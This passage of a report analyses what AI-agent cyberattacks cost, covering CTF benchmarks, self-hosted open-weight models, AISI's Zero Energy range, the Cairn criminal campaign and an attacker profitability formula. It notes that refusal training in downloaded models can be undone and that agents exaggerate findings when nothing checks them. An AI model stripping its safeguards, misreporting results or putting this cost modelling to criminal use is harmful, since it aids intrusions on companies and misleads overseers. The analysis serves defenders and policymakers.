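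A later test of V4 Pro gave a more favourable result. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* reports that the August version cost half as much per success as the highest-scoring of the four models tested on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest costs per success. Fireworks sells access to V4 Pro, so it has an interest in this result.

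### Running a model without a provider

An operator can also download an open-weight model and run it on owned or rented machines. The operator then pays by the hour instead of by the token, so the cost of a solve depends on how busy the machines are.

V4 Pro's files take up 865 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used to run the model, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so V4 Pro needs at least seven of them. Operators would normally rent a server with eight, which would cost $24 an hour at an assumed $3 per chip. Each attempt would cost $2.40 if the server completed ten an hour, or 24 cents if it completed 100.

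The server would have to complete about 65 attempts an hour to match the 37-cent cost of the hypothetical attempt at DeepSeek's peak price. If it were idle half the time, it would have to complete 130 an hour while running. Large providers can keep their machines busier by combining requests from many customers, and processing several requests together is more efficient. For someone with a few hundred challenges, paying by the token will usually be cheaper.

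Much smaller models can run on ordinary computers. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) tests models compressed to four bits per parameter, which need less than 6 gigabytes of memory. This compression shrinks a model with 8 billion parameters to about 4 gigabytes but can make it less accurate.

A computer that draws 100 watts uses about 1.5 cents of electricity per hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the trained Qwen3-8B needed an hour per attempt and kept its 23% solve rate, each solve would cost about 6.5 cents in electricity, compared with the estimate of 0.7 cents at the token prices in *Cyber-Zero*.

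Anyone who trains a model also has to recover the cost of training it. Zhuo and colleagues generated about 18,600 transcripts before filtering, each using two copies of DeepSeek-V3. If each transcript cost twice as much as one of DeepSeek-V3's successful attempts, the full set cost roughly $1,100. If training and failed experiments brought the total to $5,000, the trained Qwen3-32B would recover it after about 7,000 solves when compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 64,000 when compared with its teacher, DeepSeek-V3. Someone who downloads an already trained model avoids this cost.

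Besides any savings, self-hosting lets a company keep confidential code on its own machines and lets an attacker avoid a provider's oversight. AISI notes that developers can't monitor downloaded copies or ban their users, and that people with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Refusals had little effect on AISI's tests of open-weight models, but they stopped most of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts on Cybench.

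### Hard tasks still need the strongest models

Many small models remain far behind the leaders. In additional Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Step 3.7 Flash solved 40.2% of the challenges, Qwen 3.5 Flash 35.9% and GLM 4.7 Flash 25.6%. DeepSeek v4 Flash is an exception. It solved 86.4%, about the same as the much larger Kimi K3 (86.3%) but less than GPT-5.5 (94.1%).

The gap widens on harder challenges. In CAISI's tests on 285 difficult CTF challenges, V4 Pro solved 32% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that the best combination of agent and model solved 88.9% of the easy challenges in its test, at an average of $2.35 per challenge. On the hardest challenges, half of the combinations solved one and the rest solved none, so a weak agent could cost a lot without solving any.

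The clearest evidence comes from July 2026 tests in which UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked Kimi K3 to develop working exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, so it has no finite cost per success on that outcome. The most capable closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

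On the 20-hour cyber range, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. To match their cost per success, a Kimi K3 run could cost at most a sixth or a seventh as much as one of theirs.

Cheaper models may eventually catch up on these tasks too. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks. Closed models began solving parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to do so, a few months later. But Kimi K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, where GPT-6 Astra later solved 86 challenges. AISI warns that its 4-to-7-month gap doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

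For now, a buyer can save money by trying a cheap model first and sending only its failures to a stronger one. Suppose the cheap model costs 5 cents per attempt and solves 60 of 100 challenges, while the stronger one costs $2 per attempt and solves the same 60 plus 30 more. Using the stronger model for everything costs $200, or $2.22 per solve. Using both costs $85, or 94 cents per solve, for the same 90 solves. This works well for CTF challenges because the flag check immediately identifies the failures. If the cheap model solved nothing, trying it first would add only $5 to the bill.

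## From a solved challenge to a real intrusion

Solving a CTF challenge may cost less than a dollar, but the flag has no value to a criminal. A real attacker needs a worthwhile target, a flaw that the owner hasn't fixed, and a way to profit from the access. Inference spending on a benchmark covers only part of that work, so a real intrusion of similar difficulty will normally cost more.

### Costs that a challenge leaves out

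The people who build a CTF challenge do much of the attacker's work in advance.

| Cost | In a CTF challenge | In a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | The organiser supplies one | The attacker searches for systems worth attacking |
| Building the agent | The evaluator has already done it and rarely reports the cost | The attacker builds, buys or downloads one |
| Human direction | The instructions are fixed and a program checks the answer | Someone sets goals, reads reports and decides what to pursue |
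| Infrastructure | The evaluator provides the machines | The attacker pays for servers and accounts |
| Detection | Usually nobody is watching | Defenders may block the attack, and police may trace it |
| Failed access | A solution always exists | Many systems have no flaw that the agent can exploit |
| Making money | The flag ends the task | The attacker still has to steal, sell or extort something |

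Failed attempts can multiply the token cost of a real intrusion. Suppose an agent costs $2 per attempt and solves half of its challenges, so each solve costs $4. If only one real website in 50 has a flaw of the kind it can exploit, and the attacker can't tell which one, each break-in costs $200 in tokens on average.

### Ten challenges modelled on real flaws

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten challenges, each a lab website based on a flaw that had exposed a real organisation. Wiz is a cloud security company. An experienced penetration tester first solved all ten challenges to make sure they were fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then tried them in the second half of 2025, and all three solved the same nine.

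The costs below include failed attempts, and the last column lists the bug bounties.

| Source of the original flaw | Agent's cost per success | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming company | $1 to $10 | $27,500 |
| Router company | $1 to $10 | $20,000 |
| Logistics company | Under $1 | $18,000 |
| Customer-management software company | Not solved | $12,000 |
| Domain registrar | $1 to $10 | $5,000 |
| Bank | Under $1 | $4,800 |
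| Airline | Under $1 | $3,000 |
| Financial technology company | Under $1 | $2,000 |
| App-building platform | Under $1 | None listed |
| DeepSeek | Under $1 | None listed |

The models solved the three more expensive challenges in 30% to 60% of attempts, at around $2 per attempt, or between $3.33 and $6.67 per success. Wiz Research and Irregular counted these challenges as solved because four or five attempts would probably be enough, and they believed so few were unlikely to raise an alarm. Nobody was defending the lab websites, so the experiment could not test that belief.

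The agents did worse when the researchers pointed them at the whole domain that hosted the challenges instead of a named target. They solved fewer than nine challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They moved between sites without following up on promising leads. Each success still cost only $1 to $10, but the researchers had filled the domain with vulnerable sites. An attacker searching the internet would waste many more attempts.

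The flags also made the work easier by showing the agents when they had succeeded. Wiz Research and Irregular found that agents without a clear goal reported more false positives and exaggerated minor findings. A person would have to check those reports, as Lin's team did on the university network.

In a real incident at one of Wiz's customers, an alert suggested that someone had broken into a server, and investigators wanted to know how. The agent worked for about an hour, made roughly 500 tool calls and found nothing. A human then searched more widely and found the cause in about five minutes. The comparison was uneven because the human had watched the agent fail, and the investigators had given the agent three starting points, which seem to have narrowed its search.

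### What a bounty measures

The seven solved challenges with listed bounties were worth $80,300 in total, and solving each one once would have cost less than $34 in tokens altogether. The bounties were worth more than 2,000 times the token cost, but treating the difference as profit or as a saving on human labour would be a mistake.

A company pays a bounty to learn about a flaw before a criminal uses it. The amount depends mainly on how much damage the flaw could do and how much the company is willing to spend. A flaw that takes five minutes to find can earn $20,000, while a week of searching may earn nothing because there is no flaw to find or someone else has already reported it. The human baseline cost discussed earlier is therefore a better measure of labour than bounties are.

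The lab websites also contained flaws that someone had already discovered elsewhere. A bounty hunter who had to search 1,000 sites at $2 each to find one such flaw would spend $2,000, as much as the smallest bounty in the table.

BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark built from real software flaws with known bounties, has separate tasks for finding, exploiting and patching a flaw. It measures the value of an agent's work by adding up the bounties for the flaws the agent finds or patches. By that measure, finding one $20,000 flaw counts for more than finding five $1,000 flaws, whereas a solve rate would favour the five. Readers still have to compare the bounty total with the cost of running the agent.

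A criminal might earn far more or less from a flaw than the bounty paid for it. A flaw that earns a $27,500 bounty from a gaming company might give a thief nothing to sell, while one with a $2,000 bounty might expose thousands of payment cards.

### A hardened network for $168

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes results from a much harder test, a cyber range called Zero Energy that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI deliberately left a route for attackers in an earlier range, The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy.

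| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost of $168 is a better guide to what an operator would pay, and no failed runs need to be added to it. However, 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%. At that rate, each success would cost about $228 if failed runs cost the same as successful ones, which is still less than some of the consultants discussed earlier charge per hour.

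Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions that make $168 a poor estimate of the cost of breaking into a real company.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. An ordinary customer would have had to get past refusals like those that stopped GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench. OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested had.

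A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would. The $168 therefore leaves out most of the cost of getting that foothold. AISI plans to test two starting points in the next version, one outside the network and one inside.

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. A median run of 15.4 hours would give a real team plenty of time to notice the attack. Irregular's tests suggest that a team could catch GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded on only about half of the short tasks about evading detection. If defenders stopped half of all attacks like the ones on Zero Energy, and the stopped attacks cost as much as the others, the token cost would double to $336 per success. The attacker might also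 lose servers and accounts each time an attack was stopped.

Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A real company could be harder or easier to attack, since a smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier to search.

The result still matters despite these conditions. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended network. By November, two models could reliably take over a hardened one for a few hundred dollars, and AISI expected better methods to improve their performance further. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failures don't prove that it was incapable of the task.

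### About $50 per breach

A criminal campaign from the autumn of 2026 gives a rough cost for attacks on real companies. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found control panels that their operators had left open on the web. The panels were for Cairn, free software that coordinates several AI agents working towards a goal. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) links 14 of these panels and more than 1,100 attack projects to one Chinese-speaking group.

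Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) treats the group as a single hacker and reports break-ins at websites belonging to more than 100 companies. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, includes the figures needed to estimate the cost:

- The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites over about three weeks.
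- A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours.
- The campaign used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens, according to Fagerland's estimate.

The whole campaign cost $5,000 for 1,200 attempts, an average of $4.17 each. Of these, 100 resulted in breaches, a success rate of about 8.3%. Dividing the average cost by the success rate gives $50 per breach, which includes the cost of failed attempts.

The successful attempts alone add up to about 2,300 hours, so several must have run at the same time. The hacker did very little of that work. The instructions were under 100 Chinese characters long, and automated software seems to have supplied the agents with targets.

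The $5,000 is an outside estimate, since Fagerland could watch the panels but wasn't paying the bill. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) puts the cost at around $5 per project. At that price, 1,200 projects would cost $6,000, close enough to $5,000 to suggest that the total came from multiplying a typical project's cost by the number of projects. If so, any percentage error in the $5 figure would carry over to the total.

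The actual bill also depends on how the hacker divided the work between models. The campaign seems to have used both DeepSeek and Claude Code, and a DeepSeek token can cost a small fraction of what a Claude token does. Caching could also make a large difference, and a hacker using stolen or illegally resold access might have paid much less than the list price.

The number of breaches is also uncertain. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents, and Cummins said it was investigating. Most of the other companies did not reply to Reuters, so the total relies heavily on the panels' records. Agents sometimes exaggerate their findings when there is no flag to check, although Reuters independently reviewed the hacker's activity. Some of the 1,200 attempts may also have been unfinished when Fagerland counted them, and later successes could have lowered the cost per breach.

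The table shows how the $50 would change under different assumptions. The figures for the hacker's time are invented.

| Assumption | Total cost | Breaches | Cost per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported estimate | $5,000 | 100 | $50 |
| Only half the breaches were real | $5,000 | 50 | $100 |
| Tokens cost twice as much | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| The hacker worked 100 hours at $50 an hour | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
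| All three | $15,000 | 50 | $300 |

Even $300 is cheap for access to a large company's payment system, but many of these breaches probably gave the hacker much less access than that. SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information, and Deere found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. According to Fagerland, the group seemed to want lasting access to shopping and payment systems so that it could make money later, but nobody outside the group knows whether it has made any.

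### When an attack pays

For an attacker who wants money, a campaign is profitable when

V > C/R + K

where V is the average proceeds from a break-in, counting those that earn nothing, C is the inference spending per attempt, R is the success rate on real targets, and K is all the other costs per break-in. C/R is the cost-of-pass formula again, but a success now means a break-in instead of a flag.

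The other costs grow in different ways. An attacker pays to build an agent once, so the building cost per break-in falls as the campaign grows. The attacker pays to find targets and rent servers for every attempt, including failed ones. Selling stolen data costs money only after a successful break-in.

A hypothetical campaign has the same 1,200 attempts, 100 break-ins and $50 token cost per break-in as the one Fagerland found. Preparation and the operator's time cost $10,000, or $100 per break-in. Servers and target-finding cost $1 per attempt, or $12 per break-in. Turning each break-in into money costs another $200. K is then $312, and with the $50 token cost added, the average break-in has to bring in more than $362 for the campaign to make a profit.

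| Change to the campaign | Token cost per break-in | Other costs per break-in | Proceeds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $312 | $362 |
| Tokens cost 100 times as much | $5,000 | $312 | $5,312 |
| Tokens are free | $0 | $312 | $312 |
| Defenders halve the success rate | $100 | $424 | $524 |

When the token cost falls from $5,000 to $50, targets worth between $362 and $5,312 become profitable. There may be many of these, including small shops that no skilled criminal would have spent days on. Making tokens free would lower the threshold by only another 14%, because other costs now make up most of the total. Further falls in token prices would therefore help this attacker less than a cheaper way to sell the stolen data.

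Halving the success rate raises the threshold by 45%, because each break-in needs twice as many attempts and the $10,000 of fixed costs is spread over half as many successes. Doubling the price of tokens raises the threshold by only 14%.

Some criminals using agents have stolen things they could plausibly sell. According to Claims Journal, the Israeli firm Gambit Security documented another campaign in September that breached 25 companies and took at least 600,000 credit card records, an average of 24,000 per company. At an invented price of two cents per record, each break-in would bring in $480, enough to cover the $362. But if many attackers began selling card records at once, the price might fall, which would lower V.

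The formula also allows for large differences between attackers. An attacker who fears prison should count that risk as part of K, but one in a country that doesn't prosecute such crimes may ignore it. A state looking for secrets may accept a higher cost than any thief would.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a change much like the one in the hypothetical campaign. He warns in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that attackers can now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a once unimaginable scale. A weakness is easier to tolerate when exploiting it costs an attacker more than the attack would earn.

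In early November, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws software makers were finding. Later that month, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the lower costs to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The NCSC named Cairn as one of the tools.

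The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that standard security practices could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Those practices lower R, and in the hypothetical campaign a lower success rate raised every cost except the cost of selling the data. The agents are noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. A company can also reduce V by storing less data that a thief could sell.

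In Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's agent that damages one website can move on to the next, while a defender's agent that makes a similar mistake may shut down its own company's systems. Attackers also need only one usable flaw, but defenders have to find and fix as many as possible.

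### What it costs to find and fix flaws

The best-known cost figure for automated defence comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams reached the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, where their systems had to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task. The systems found 54 and patched 43 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average patch took 45 minutes.

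The $152 is the cost of a successful task, although DARPA's announcement doesn't make that clear. The results slides in Carney, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, label it "cost per task success", and Kathleen Fisher described it the same way in a DARPA podcast. A successful task could be a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, a correct assessment of a bug report, or a bundle linking these, so each of the seven teams could have several successes from one flaw.

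The $152 figure also seems to exclude most of what the teams spent. According to Carney's slides, they spent $359,000 in the final, $82,000 of it on language models and the rest on other computing. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, which is more than the 2,016 possible for seven teams with four kinds of success on 72 flaws, assuming each kind counted once per flaw. Dividing only the $82,000 gives about 540, or 77 per team, which is much more plausible. If DARPA calculated it that way, including the other computing would raise the cost to about $670 per success.

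Tokens were usually most of the bill on CTF challenges, but here they were less than a quarter of it.

A software maintainer may care more about the cost of each distinct flaw. Dividing the full $359,000 by the 72 flaws gives about $5,000 each. This overstates what one team would pay, because several teams often found the same flaw, though no single team found all of them.

DARPA compares its $152 with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison has the same problem as the one in Wiz Research and Irregular's table, and it also leaves out the two years that teams spent developing their systems. The top three teams won $8.5 million between them, almost 24 times what all seven spent in the final. Later users can avoid most of that development cost because DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source, and attackers who download Cairn save in the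 same way.

Defenders also have work to do after an agent finds a flaw. When AISI used agents to test the security of its own research environment, one model found a serious attack path for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens. The attack would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data, and AISI has since fixed the weakness. But the agents that analysed source code produced so many reports that AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort the important ones from the rest. AISI had expected source-code analysis to need little human time, but it needed the most of any method. At an assumed £100 an hour, ten hours of sorting would have cost as much as all the tokens.
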